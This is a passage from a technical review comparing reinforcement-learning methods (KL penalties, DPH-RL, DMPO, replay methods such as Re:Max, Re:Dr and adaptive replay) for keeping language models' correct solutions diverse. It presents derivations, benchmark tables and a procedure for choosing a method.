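This penalty averages over all of the reference's responses, including its wrong ones. To find the best policy, let $\lambda$ be the multiplier that keeps the probabilities summing to one. Setting the derivative for each response to zero gives

$$\pi(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\lambda - 1}\ \text{ if correct}, \qquad \pi(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\lambda}\ \text{ if wrong}$$

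Every correct response is multiplied by the same number, so the correct shares keep the reference proportions. Wrong responses are multiplied by a smaller number, but it is never zero. Adding up the probabilities gives an equation for the policy's correct mass:

$$P^2 - (1-\beta)P - \beta Z = 0$$

With $Z = 0.40$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the solution is $P = 0.942$, which leaves about 5.8% of the probability on wrong answers. A reverse-KL penalty with the same coefficient would leave only 0.007%. Rearranging the equation gives $\beta = P(1-P)/(P-Z)$, the coefficient needed for a target accuracy $P$.

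The forward penalty has a practical advantage when prompts vary in difficulty:

| Reference's correct mass | Reverse KL, β = 0.30 | Forward KL, β = 0.30 | Forward KL, β = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| 0.90 | 0.996 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

At the optimum, the correct mass is above $1-\beta$ however hard the prompt is. One coefficient can therefore suit a whole dataset, although some wrong answers always remain. The penalty also protects rare solutions better during training than the reverse-KL penalty does. In the softmax model, it changes D's logit at a rate of $\beta(0.02 - \pi_D)$. When $\beta = 0.1$ and D's probability is 0.0004, this rate is about 0.002, roughly ten times that of the reverse-KL penalty.

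### DPH-RL in practice

*The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) starts from an objective of this kind, but its method, DPH-RL, solves a different problem. Before training, DPH-RL samples the reference model eight times on each prompt. Prompts that the model answers correctly often enough (at least six times for the Llama model, seven for Qwen) go into a near-perfect set. DPH-RL then samples one more response to each of these prompts and keeps it if it is correct.

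On prompts with near-perfect accuracy, the forward-KL version trains only on the stored correct responses, with no reward. This is rejection-sampling fine-tuning, so its target is the success-conditioned reference, and it doesn't deliberately keep wrong answers. On all other prompts, the forward-KL version uses the ordinary reward with no penalty. That reward doesn't favor any particular split of probability among correct responses, so diversity on these prompts can be preserved only through what the network learns from the near-perfect ones.

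Storing one response per prompt is also a weak way to preserve several solutions, because the loss for that prompt alone is lowest when the policy always produces the stored response. A second version replaces forward KL with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure that stays finite when a solution disappears. This makes it more stable but less effective at restoring lost solutions. If a stored response has fallen to 2% of its reference probability, the Jensen–Shannon loss pushes that probability up only about 3% as strongly as forward KL does.

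Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write database queries for the Bird dataset. They also tested it on Spider, which has different databases. "One answer" means the response the model produces when it always chooses the most likely token.

| Training | Bird, one answer | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, one answer | Spider, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 75.0% | 71.0% | 93.2% |
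| GRPO | 58.5% | 67.7% | 73.0% | 80.6% |
| Reverse-KL penalty | 60.0% | 71.8% | 71.0% | 80.6% |
| DPH-RL, forward KL | 60.4% | 71.6% | 77.4% | 85.7% |
| DPH-RL, Jensen–Shannon | 62.8% | 72.4% | 76.0% | 84.1% |
| Jensen–Shannon, both losses on all data | 57.4% | 76.6% | 71.8% | 90.3% |

Forward and reverse KL performed about equally on Bird, but forward KL solved more problems on Spider, both with one attempt and with sixteen. Forward KL also reduced forgetting of mathematics after the database training. Average pass@k on six mathematics benchmarks was 60.4% before training, 61.0% after DPH-RL with forward KL, 52.4% after GRPO and 48.5% with the reverse-KL penalty.

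The model in the last row of the table was trained using the whole dataset for both the reward and the divergence. It had the highest pass@16 of any trained model on both datasets. On Bird, its pass@16 also exceeded the starting model's, but its single-answer accuracy was below GRPO's. Li and colleagues recommend a compromise, which puts a prompt in the near-perfect set only if all eight samples are correct and stores all eight. On Bird, that version scored 61.4% with one answer and 73.5% at pass@16. These figures measure coverage, and Li and colleagues do not compare each correct query's share of the probability with its share under the reference.

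### Matching a distribution within each group

DMPO, from Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, also aims to approximate forward KL, but its target contains no reference model. For each group of $G$ responses sampled from the policy, it assigns target weights based on their rewards:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{r_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{G} e^{r_j/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ is a temperature. With right-or-wrong rewards, every correct response in the group gets the same weight, and every wrong one gets a smaller weight. If $\tau$ is small and $n$ responses are correct, each correct one gets about $1/n$. The target therefore has no way to preserve the reference proportions, and it can't restore a solution that is missing from the group.

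DMPO compares this target with a second distribution, $q_i \propto e^{\phi_i}$, where $\phi_i$ is the policy's average log-probability per token for response $i$. It adds the mean squared difference between $p$ and $q$ to GRPO's loss. When all the responses in a group are correct, the difference is zero if they have the same average log-probability, but they are then equally likely only if they have the same length. If a 100-token solution and a 110-token solution both average −0.5 nats per token, the longer one is 0.7% as likely as the shorter one. The paper overlooks this length normalization when it claims that a perfect match makes sampling proportional to $e^{r/\tau}$.

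Averaging over tokens also makes the loss nearly insensitive to collapse on long responses. Suppose a group from the trained example contains three A's and one D, each 1,000 tokens long. A is 144 times as likely as D, but their log-probabilities differ by only 0.005 nats per token. DMPO's second distribution therefore gives each A 0.2503 and D 0.2491, already close to the target of 0.25 for all four.

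The squared error weakens the correction further, because its gradient with respect to $\phi_i$ shrinks toward zero as $q_i$ does. DMPO uses it because the ratio $p_i/q_i$ in the forward-KL gradient can become very large. But that ratio multiplies the gradient of $q_i$, which shrinks in proportion to $q_i$, so the two effects cancel. The forward-KL gradient with respect to $\phi_i$ is $q_i - p_i$, which never exceeds 1 in size.

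DMPO improved results on hard optimization problems, such as finding short routes, where solutions differ in quality. Its average quality relative to strong known solutions was 43.9% on text problems, compared with 40.1% for GRPO, and 43.1% on problems with images, compared with 38.4% for GRPO. It also improved mathematical reasoning by 2.0%. These scores do not measure how many distinct solutions of equal quality the model finds, so they are not evidence that DMPO preserves them.

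## Replaying stored examples of each solution

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning and CoKL train on stored responses from the reference model, so the policy can learn from a solution it no longer produces. Replay can extend this to solutions found during training by saving correct responses and continuing to train on them, even after the policy stops producing them.

### Why a bonus cannot restore a missing solution

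A bonus for rare or different solutions has no effect on strategy D if no response in the group uses D. If D's probability has fallen to one in a million, D has about a 0.01% chance of appearing among the 128 responses per prompt that d'Aliberti and colleagues sampled during training.

They also prove that, in the softmax model, if no advantage is larger than $B$, the average size of the update to the logit of a solution with probability $\pi$ is at most $2B\pi(1-\pi)$, which shrinks to zero as $\pi$ does. Inverse probability scaling raises the reward as a solution gets rarer, but in a group of 16 the reward can be at most 16 times its usual value.

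In *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*, Li, Galhotra and Cardie measured how often a type of solution recovers after becoming rare. Their toy policy chooses among 300 responses, some of which belong to one of two correct modes. They trained it 900 times with GRPO and a KL penalty, varying the group size, the penalty and the starting balance. In 92.4% of runs, one mode became so rare that a group contained fewer than one example of it on average. Only 2.6% of those modes rose back above that level within the next 200 updates.

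### How Re:Max and Re:Dr work

d'Aliberti and colleagues add replay to two existing algorithms. They call the combination with MaxRL Re:Max and the combination with Dr. GRPO Re:Dr. Each training prompt has its own buffer, which starts empty. One update has five steps:

1. Sample 16 responses to a prompt. The verifier marks each one and identifies the solution mode of the correct ones.
2. Compute the usual advantages from these 16 responses.
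3. Store one correct response for each mode that is not yet in the prompt's buffer. A buffer holds up to 16 modes and never replaces or removes an example.
4. Take the next non-empty buffer in a fixed rotation, usually one that belongs to another prompt, and compute the replay loss on all its examples.
5. Update the policy on the ordinary loss plus the weighted replay loss.

For a buffer $\mathcal{B}$ that holds one example $e_c$ of each mode $c$, the replay loss is

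$$L_{\text{replay}} = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{B}|}\sum_{c \in \mathcal{B}} \frac{\log \pi_\theta(e_c \mid x)}{|e_c|}$$

where $|e_c|$ is the example's length in tokens. Every mode has the same weight, so a solution found once gets as much practice as one found a hundred times. The loss enters the update with a coefficient of $0.10\,(G-1)/G^2$. Apart from the division by length, this is a tenth of the weight that Dr. GRPO gives to the only correct response in a group.

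Replay takes little extra time or storage. With the half-billion-parameter model, it added 2.4% to the time spent on updates. The largest average buffer storage in any run was 444 kB.

### What the guarantee covers

In the softmax model, replay changes a stored solution's logit at the rate $\lambda(1/k - \pi)$, where $\lambda$ is the replay weight, $k$ is the number of stored solutions and $\pi$ is the solution's probability. This rate stays positive as $\pi$ goes to zero. In the trained example, strategies A to D have probabilities of 0.72, 0.20, 0.025 and 0.005. If all four are stored and $\lambda = 0.1$, D's logit rises at a rate of 0.025 instead of 0.00025, and A's falls at 0.011 instead of rising at 0.036.

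d'Aliberti and colleagues prove that no stored solution can vanish under these conditions. The proof assumes that the buffer no longer changes, that the replay weight is constant, and that training follows the exact average gradient in very small steps. It also gives every mode its own logit, with no shared network weights. With the ordinary reward, such training never lowers $P - \lambda L_{\text{replay}}$. Since the correct mass $P$ cannot exceed 1, the replay loss cannot grow without limit, as it would if a stored solution's probability went to zero.

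However, the guaranteed minimum can be extremely small. For the four-strategy prompt with $\lambda = 0.1$, the proof guarantees each strategy a probability of only about $10^{-22}$ when training starts from the reference model. Experiments are needed to determine whether replay keeps solutions common enough to be useful.

### Tests of replay

d'Aliberti and colleagues compared each method with the same algorithm without replay, on ModeBench problems that the models had not trained on. The three models had between 0.5 and 3 billion parameters. Replay raised average pass@8 by 28 to 44 percentage points over Dr. GRPO and by 13 to 31 over MaxRL. It raised PCMD by 0.13 to 0.29 and by 0.05 to 0.30.

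Re:Max improved accuracy partly by preventing failures that occur in ordinary training. In single runs with Qwen2.5-7B, MaxRL's pass@8 on the equation-solving task MathIR fell from 22.7% to zero, while Re:Max reached 74.4%. On PantryPlan, both methods ended well below the untrained model's 88%, and Re:Max had slightly lower PCMD than MaxRL.

To test the equal weights, the researchers trained another version that weighted each stored mode by how often it had appeared in the policy's rollouts. With the half-billion-parameter model, equal weights produced an average of 0.32 more distinct correct solutions per prompt in eight samples, not counting the first correct one. Pass@8 differed by one percentage point, with a margin of error of about 13 points. The extra solutions came mainly from graph coloring, Countdown and PantryPlan.

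Another version stored only the first solution found for each prompt. PCMD averaged 0.004 without replay, 0.218 with one stored solution and 0.372 with Re:Dr, so one example per prompt gave more than half of the benefit. This doesn't follow from the softmax model, in which replaying one solution should favor only that solution. One possible explanation is that the stored solutions differ in kind from prompt to prompt, and the shared network weights carry this variety over to new prompts.

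Replay also helped the half-billion-parameter model on harder problems. It raised average pass@8 and PCMD for both algorithms on each of the first three difficulty levels. On Level 2 graph coloring, pass@8 was 20.2% with Dr. GRPO and 76.3% with Re:Dr, and the effective number of modes rose from 1.04 to 1.55. But on Level 2 MathIR, all four methods still produced barely more than one solution per problem.

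The most practical test removes an option from the task and checks whether any of four correct answers still works. The table shows how much replay raised the chance that at least one still works, in percentage points.

| Task | Re:Dr, one option removed | Re:Max, one removed | Re:Dr, two removed | Re:Max, two removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph coloring | 19.7 | 11.0 | 23.7 | 12.5 |
| Countdown | 9.6 | 0.1 | 6.1 | −4.9 |
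| Python factors | 7.7 | 5.7 | 10.1 | 8.2 |
| MathIR | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| PantryPlan | 9.8 | 6.6 | 7.2 | 4.9 |

The test always starts with four correct answers, so a higher success rate alone cannot explain these gains. On MathIR, replay added almost no variety and also gave almost no protection.

### Equal shares or reference proportions

The weights in the replay loss determine which shares it favors. Suppose each stored mode $c$ has weight $w_c$, and the weights sum to one. Leaving aside wording and length, the loss splits in the same way as forward KL, apart from the constant $H(w)$:

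$$-\sum_{c} w_c \log \pi_\theta(c) = H(w) - \log P_{\mathcal{B}} + \mathrm{KL}(w \,\|\, q_{\mathcal{B}})$$

where $P_{\mathcal{B}}$ is the total probability of the stored modes and $q_{\mathcal{B}}$ is how the policy divides it among them. With equal weights, the loss is lowest when every stored mode has the same share and everything else, including correct solutions that are not in the buffer, has zero probability.

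In real training, equal weights move the modes toward equal probabilities but need not produce them, because each example is only one wording of its mode and the loss averages over tokens. On PantryPlan, Re:Dr's PCMD was far below the reference model's, and equal shares would score higher than the reference model, so replay reached neither target. If a cheat passes the verifier even once, it stays in the buffer permanently, and equal weights train the model on it as much as on a legitimate solution.

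If each solution's weight were its share of the reference model's correct responses, the same formula would favor the success-conditioned reference. On the four-strategy prompt, the weights would be 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. With $\lambda = 0.1$, D's logit would still rise after D had vanished, but at a rate of 0.005 instead of 0.025. This version would not need a rule for grouping solutions, because a random sample of the reference's correct responses has the right proportions on average.

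That conclusion follows from the formula, but d'Aliberti and colleagues did not test it. Their frequency-weighted version used the policy's own frequencies, which change as the policy collapses, so it is not a test of the conclusion. The forward-KL version of DPH-RL, which Li and colleagues describe as a form of experience replay, comes closer to one. But it covers only prompts that the reference almost always solves, and Li and colleagues did not measure the shares. The best evidence comes from the small-network test, in which CoKL kept the shares closer to the reference's than other penalties did.

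### Replaying only what the policy is losing

Li, Galhotra and Cardie fill their buffer before training. They sample the reference model 128 times on each problem, keep the correct responses, and choose up to three whose embeddings are far apart. Their method, targeted adaptive replay (TAR), trains on a stored response only if the policy assigns it a lower probability than the reference model does.

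For a response of $T$ tokens, the method computes

$$b = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t)\big], \qquad g = \max(1 - e^{-b},\, 0)$$

where each token's probability depends on the prompt and the text before it. The gate $g$ multiplies the response's replay loss, so there is no replay when $b$ is zero or negative. A similar weight for each token directs the correction to the tokens that have become less likely. If a 500-token solution has become 148 times less likely because of one token, the gate is only 0.01, but that token gets the whole correction.

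The gate stops replaying a stored response once the policy gives it at least the reference model's probability, which is lower than its probability under the success-conditioned reference. If each strategy on the four-strategy prompt is one stored response, a policy that gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.80, 0.12, 0.06 and 0.02 triggers no replay, because no strategy is less likely than before training. Yet A's share of correct answers has grown from 50% to 80%, and D's has shrunk from 5% to 2%. Dividing each response's reference probability by the reference model's total probability of a correct answer would correct the threshold in theory, but this too is untested.

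The researchers trained two Qwen2.5 models and averaged the results over six mathematics benchmarks. Diversity here is the embedding diversity of correct answers.

| Training | 0.5B: pass@1, pass@8 | 0.5B: diversity | 1.5B: pass@1, pass@8 | 1.5B: diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.9%, 44.2% | 0.056 | 36.7%, 59.9% | 0.057 |
| GRPO | 24.8%, 45.4% | 0.036 | 37.9%, 60.2% | 0.038 |
| GRPO with constant replay | 21.7%, 45.3% | 0.049 | 37.6%, 59.3% | 0.052 |
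| Adaptive replay | 24.9%, 46.9% | 0.047 | 41.2%, 61.1% | 0.046 |

Adaptive replay recovered about half of the diversity that GRPO lost. The gains in pass@8 are weak evidence because most of them come from solving two or three more problems on the 40-problem AMC benchmark. The larger model's gain in pass@1 is spread more broadly.

With adaptive replay, training made between 0% and 4% of correct reference solutions at least ten times less likely, which is the threshold the researchers used for forgetting. This held even for questions that were not in the training set.

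The tests do not show that the response-level gate itself is necessary. Without it, the policy stayed close to the reference and pass@1 reached only 38.5% on the larger model. But the gate also weakens replay overall, and the researchers report no run that removed the gate and lowered the replay coefficient to compensate.

### RLEP

In *RLEP*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) used replay to speed up training and improve accuracy, without trying to balance solutions. They first trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 400 steps with a variant of GRPO, then sampled 64 answers per question from the trained model and stored the correct ones. They then restarted from the original model and added two stored answers to each group of 16 new ones, computing the advantages over all 18.

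At step 135, the second run matched the best AIME 2024 score that the first run had reached at step 380. The best accuracy rose from 38.2% to 39.9% on AIME 2024 and from 19.8% to 22.3% on AIME 2025. On AMC 2023, accuracy rose from 77.0% to 82.2%. Replaying failed answers as well brought no measurable improvement. The experiments did not measure diversity.

RLEP has two weaknesses as a way to keep several solutions. First, the stored answers come from a model that may already have collapsed. When d'Aliberti and colleagues adapted RLEP to Dr. GRPO and trained the half-billion-parameter model, the stored answers to a typical prompt contained only 1.00 to 1.02 solution modes. Second, the stored answers share a baseline with new answers, so their influence falls as the policy improves. If all 16 new answers are correct, every advantage is zero and replay has no effect.

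Collecting the stored answers during training partly solved the first problem. With this change, the adapted RLEP reached an average PCMD of 0.133 and a pass@8 of 58.3%, compared with 0.004 and 44.4% for Dr. GRPO without replay. Its PCMD was still far below Re:Dr's 0.372.

### Undiscovered solutions, grouping rules and old samples

Replay can keep only solutions that the model has already sampled. With the half-billion-parameter model, Re:Dr's buffers held an average of 1.15 to 6.88 modes, depending on the task. Li, Galhotra and Cardie found no correct reference response for 20% of their training problems with their smaller model and 13% with their larger one. Re:Dr's limit of 16 modes also matters for the Python task, where the average problem has far more known solutions.

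Re:Max and Re:Dr also need a program to distinguish solution modes. If the verifier checks only a final number, each buffer holds one example. In that setting, Re:Dr still had higher pass@32 than Dr. GRPO on six mathematics benchmarks, including 85.0% against 76.7% on AMC 2023. Re:Max, however, performed about as well as MaxRL. Adaptive replay uses embeddings instead of exact modes, so differences in style can affect which responses it stores.

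Stored responses also become outdated as the policy changes. *DyJR* (2026) uses recent successes as the reference for a Jensen–Shannon penalty. Its average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 34.1% when it kept responses for up to 8 training steps, 32.9% for up to 16, 31.7% for up to 32 and 30.9% for up to 64, compared with 29.8% for GRPO. But longer storage helped when a stricter rule admitted few responses to the buffer. In a test from *RLVR without Ineffective Samples* (2026), training collapsed when responses were replayed from a large buffer regardless of their age.

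Part of the problem is specific to methods that reuse old responses in the policy gradient and weight them to correct for the change in the policy. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a few samples then dominate the update, and that a sample's effective contribution shrinks exponentially with the KL divergence between the old and new policies. The likelihood loss in Re:Max has no such weights, so it avoids this source of noise but can still keep the policy close to outdated responses.

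Discarding old samples works against the purpose of replay, because a solution that the policy stopped producing long ago remains only in those samples. *DyJR* keeps samples for only eight steps, so it can slow the loss of a solution but has no stored example of it once the policy has gone more than eight steps without producing it. *DyJR* still preserved more variety than GRPO. On 50 mathematics problems with 16 attempts each, a judge model found at least two strategies for 78% of problems before training, 12% after GRPO and 58% after *DyJR*, although it also counted coherent strategies that led to wrong answers.

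## How the methods compare and how to choose

Papers on diversity usually test a new method against GRPO and a few alternatives, and each paper uses its own models, tasks and measures. Two studies tested enough methods under the same settings to allow a broader comparison.

### Seven methods on mathematics benchmarks

In *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (UCPO), Lochab, Li and Zhang trained three models on 10,000 competition-style problems and tested them on five benchmarks. They compared UCPO with GRPO, pass@k training (using Chen, Qin and colleagues' formula) and four other methods. Ent-Reg adds an entropy bonus to the objective, and Ent-Adv adds one to the advantages. KL-Cov applies a KL penalty only to the tokens whose updates reduce entropy most. FGRPO gives less weight to prompts that the model usually solves. In the table, each model's column gives average pass@1, then average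 pass@64, in percent.

| Method | DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Equation diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 41.8, 74.8 | 47.4, 79.7 | 34.1, 68.4 | 0.182 |
| KL-Cov | 41.1, 74.0 | 48.8, 81.7 | 31.6, 70.3 | 0.174 |
| Ent-Reg | 41.6, 75.0 | 48.0, 81.7 | 31.4, 69.0 | 0.154 |
| Ent-Adv | 40.1, 75.5 | 46.4, 83.1 | 32.1, 72.4 | 0.181 |
| Pass@k training | 35.1, 77.9 | 42.7, 79.9 | 28.8, 71.1 | 0.187 |
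| FGRPO | 39.1, 77.4 | 46.7, 81.2 | 31.8, 71.6 | 0.184 |
| UCPO | 39.7, 78.3 | 47.6, 83.3 | 33.9, 73.2 | 0.215 |

UCPO had the highest pass@64 on all three models, 3.5 to 4.8 points above GRPO, and never lost more than about two points of pass@1. On Qwen2.5-7B, solving six more AIME problems accounts for 4.0 of the 4.8 points. UCPO led the next-best method by only 0.2 to 0.8 points. One AIME problem changes the average by 0.67 points, so these results can't establish that UCPO is better than the next-best method.

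Compared with GRPO, Pass@k training lowered pass@1 by 4.7 to 6.7 points and raised pass@64 by about three points on two models and 0.2 on the third. Its equation diversity was barely above GRPO's, as expected, because the objective doesn't depend on how probability is divided among correct solutions. Ent-Reg had the lowest equation diversity, so rewarding randomness in token choice did not produce more varied equations in correct answers. The tables give no scores for the starting models, so they show which methods did better than others but not how much of the original variety each method kept.

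### Replay and eight rivals on ModeBench

d'Aliberti and colleagues compared replay with eight other methods by training Qwen2.5-0.5B on the easiest level of ModeBench, with five runs per task. Five of the eight are familiar: GRPO, Dr. GRPO, MaxRL, UCPO and the adapted RLEP. GAPO adjusts the rewards of correct responses according to how common their solution mode is in the group. SetPO rewards each response for what it adds to the variety of meanings in the group. Semantic-MaxEnt pays a bonus for modes that have been rare among past and current successes.

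Re:Max raised average PCMD by 0.320 over Dr. GRPO. GAPO raised it by 0.225, SetPO by 0.066 and MaxRL by 0.020, and the other four methods gained less than 0.01 each. Re:Max also had the highest average pass@8, 36 points above Dr. GRPO, followed by Re:Dr at 34 points above.

Most of the competing methods' gains came from one or two tasks. GAPO gained 0.653 on PantryPlan and 0.340 on Countdown, which make up almost 90% of its average gain. SetPO gained 0.266 on PantryPlan and little elsewhere. Replay helped on more tasks, but also unevenly. The next table shows final PCMD by task, including the version of RLEP that collects its stored answers during training.

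| Task | Dr. GRPO | RLEP, answers collected during training | Re:Dr |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph coloring | 0.003 | 0.344 | 0.711 |
| Countdown | 0.017 | 0.054 | 0.538 |
| Python factors | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.111 |
| MathIR | 0.000 | 0.013 | 0.018 |
| PantryPlan | 0.000 | 0.254 | 0.484 |
| Average | 0.004 | 0.133 | 0.372 |

Some large differences in accuracy may be luck. SetPO raised pass@8 on the Python task from 33.8% to 83.4%. But in the tuning experiments of d'Aliberti and colleagues, Python runs ended at either about 17% or 100%. Five such runs would average about 33.8% if one reached 100%, and about 83.4% if four did.

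The researchers did not tune the rival methods for ModeBench. Those methods might improve with tuning, since tuning Dr. GRPO separately for each task raised its pass@8 by 3 to 14 points on four of the five tasks. But tuning did not make Dr. GRPO diverse. Its PCMD stayed below 0.1 on graph coloring and PantryPlan, the two tasks where the researchers compared the tuned version with Re:Dr.

UCPO's poor result is especially hard to interpret because the method was run with a weak correction ($\tau = 0.2$), and UCPO can act only on groups with both right and wrong answers. In the Dr. GRPO runs, 36% of groups on MathIR and only 1.5% on Python were of this kind.

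There is little evidence about how replay performs on problems written by people. In a test on Codeforces programming problems, with eight used for training, replay raised the fraction of correct rollouts by 1.4 percentage points, a small gain in accuracy rather than variety.

In each of these comparisons, a team tested its own method and found that it performed best. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* also tested its own method, adaptive replay, which had the best average pass@1 and pass@8. None of the three comparisons trained a model larger than 7 billion parameters. The rankings also depend on the setting. UCPO led on the mathematics benchmarks but made almost no difference on ModeBench, and the rank bonus helped in Lean but hurt on ordinary mathematics. A method's target and how it treats rare solutions are therefore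 better guides for choosing it than its place in any one ranking.

### How close any method comes to the success-conditioned reference

Neither broad comparison measures the distance between a trained language model and its success-conditioned reference. Gains in pass@k are not evidence that this distance is small, because pass@k depends only on the total probability the model assigns to correct solutions.

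Yu and colleagues found that pass@64 and the effective number of strategies can move in opposite directions. Four of their six trained 3-billion-parameter models had a higher pass@64 on MATH500 than the untrained model, but all six had a lower effective number of strategies. Among the trained models, those that kept more strategies tended to have higher pass@64, and the two rankings matched exactly for the five 7-billion-parameter models with both measurements. This is suggestive, but each model was trained only once, and the effective number of strategies doesn't show whether each strategy kept its original share.

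*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* measured the distance between shares directly in its tests of CoKL, but only on a small network.

The closest measurement on language models is the forgetting test of Li, Galhotra and Cardie, which counts a correct reference solution as forgotten if training made it at least ten times less likely. Models trained with GRPO forgot many solutions, including solutions to problems outside the training set. Models trained with adaptive replay forgot at most 4%, and constant replay of all the stored solutions did about as well.

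Their threshold is loose, however. In the trained example used throughout, D's probability falls from 0.02 to 0.005, a factor of four, so D does not count as forgotten, even though its share of correct answers falls from 5% to 0.5%. The success-conditioned reference gives D a probability of 0.05, so D could fall to a twenty-fifth of that target before this test counted it as forgotten.

Accuracy is another check, because a model that matched the target perfectly would solve every solvable problem on its first attempt. Before fine-tuning, the half-billion-parameter model of Li, Galhotra and Cardie solved 44.2% of test problems within eight attempts. After fine-tuning on stored correct responses, its pass@1 was only 22.2%. The fine-tuned model was therefore far from the target on new problems, however it divided probability among correct solutions. This was an imperfect test of fine-tuning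 on filtered samples, because the stored set was small and selected for variety.

The next table puts these results together with those for the other methods.

| Method | Correct shares at the optimum | Main measurements on language models | How close to the success-conditioned reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering reference samples | Reference proportions | None needed | Exact, by definition |
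| Ordinary reward, no KL penalty | No preference | Accuracy, pass@k, PCMD | Far; PCMD usually falls |
| Reverse-KL penalty | Reference proportions | Accuracy, pass@k, PCMD | Similar PCMD on PantryPlan with a strong penalty; shares not compared |
| CoKL | Reference proportions | Retention of mathematical ability | Closest on a small network; unknown on language models |
| Fine-tuning on filtered samples; α-DPG | Reference proportions | Accuracy, pass@k, variety of Lean proofs | Variety close in Lean at low α; accuracy well short |
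| DPH-RL with forward KL | Reference proportions on prompts the reference nearly always solves; no preference elsewhere | Accuracy, pass@k | Unknown |
| FlowRL and GFlowRL | Reference proportions, shifted toward longer responses | Accuracy, judge ratings of all attempts | Unknown |
| Pass@k training; MaxRL | No preference with an ordinary verifier | Accuracy, pass@k | No evidence that they approach it |
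| UCPO; MARA; inverse probability scaling | Equal shares | Pass@k, equation diversity, coverage of known answers | Not their target |
| Re:Dr and Re:Max | Equal shares among stored modes | Pass@8, PCMD | Not their target |
| Adaptive replay | No preference while stored responses keep their reference probability | Accuracy, embedding diversity, forgetting | Few large losses; proportions unknown |

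### Filtering instead of training

Sampling a model and keeping only its correct responses is the only method certain to reach the success-conditioned reference, and it involves no training. *Balancing Reference Guidance and Free Generation in Trajectory Rollouts for Reasoning RL* (Wang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) points out that this draws exactly from the model's distribution conditioned on success. For a prompt with correct mass $Z$, getting one correct response takes $1/Z$ samples on average. On the four-strategy prompt, that is 2.5 samples, and six are enough 95% of the time.

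Hard prompts use most of the samples. If the correct mass is 0.40 for half of the prompts and 0.001 for the other half, each accepted answer takes about 500 samples on average. Limiting the number of attempts doesn't distort the distribution of accepted answers for any prompt, but it leaves some prompts unanswered.

Filtering also requires a verifier when the model is in use. Unit tests, proof checkers and graph-coloring rules can still be used then, but a mathematics verifier that compares the response with a known answer can't, because the user doesn't have the answer.

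Where both options are possible, the choice depends on how many answers someone needs. A trained model that is right 95% of the time takes 1.05 samples per correct answer, which saves 1.45 samples on the four-strategy prompt. If training uses as much compute as generating a million samples, the savings make up for it after about 690,000 correct answers. For an image generator, Bhatnagar (2026), in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, estimated that the savings would make up for 1,000 GPU-hours of training after about 134,000 prompts, compared with picking the best of 16 images for each prompt.

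Training first and correcting the shares afterwards can take more samples than filtering. One could sample the trained policy and accept each correct response with a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta$. In the trained example, this would accept every D, 60% of C's, 15% of B's and 7% of A's. Each accepted answer would take about ten samples, compared with 2.5 for filtering.

Raising the sampling temperature is simpler but has no fixed target. When d'Aliberti and colleagues raised GPT-5.6 Sol's temperature from 0 to 2 with reasoning turned off, the average number of distinct correct solutions in eight samples rose from 0.67 to 1.15, but the share of correct responses fell from 62.1% to 55.9%. Raising Kimi K3's temperature from 1.0 to 1.5 cut accuracy from 96.6% to 21.3%, largely because most responses ran to the length limit.

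On the hardest prompts, a known solution can help produce training data. The model continues from the solution's opening, and the developer keeps the result if it is correct and uses the known solution otherwise. Wang and colleagues calculated how far this data is from the success-conditioned distribution. If $Q$ is the distribution of the resulting data and $r$ is the known solution, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, p^*) = \log\frac{Z}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(r)} - dS + (1-d)\log(1-d)$$

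where $d$ is the probability that the model finishes correctly in a different way, and $S$ is the negative log-probability of the part of $r$ that it didn't see. Suppose $Z$ is 0.001 and the reference gives $r$ a probability of $e^{-50}$. Training on $r$ alone would put the data 43.1 nats from the target. An opening that leaves $S = 30$ and gives $d = 0.5$ reduces this to 27.7. The responses are correct, but they are still a poor sample of the reference's own solutions.

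### A procedure for choosing and checking a method

The first step is to estimate the reference model's correct mass on each prompt, which is the total probability it gives to correct responses, by sampling the model and running the verifier on the samples. If none of 128 samples is correct, the correct mass is probably below about 2.3%. It helps to read some of the accepted responses to look for cheats, and to repair the verifier if necessary. The correct responses are worth keeping, some for training and the rest for testing.

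The second step is to choose a target and a unit of diversity. Reference proportions are a good target if the verifier may have undiscovered flaws or the reference model's preferences are worth keeping. Equal shares are better if any solution could stop working, and coverage is better if someone will draw many samples and check them all. Diversity is best measured in the unit that matters in use, usually the strategy.

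**3. Choose the method that fits the target.** Filter if a verifier will be available in use and the expected number of answers is too small to repay training. Otherwise:

- For reference proportions, start with a KL penalty and set $\beta$ from the desired accuracy. If the shares drift, add stored correct responses from the reference, as CoKL does.
- For equal shares, use inverse probability scaling or replay with equal weights, provided that a program can identify the solution modes.
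- For coverage, try MaxRL before pass@k training if single-attempt accuracy also matters.
- For prompts that the reference never solves, find a source of correct responses first, because none of these objectives can preserve solutions that nobody has.

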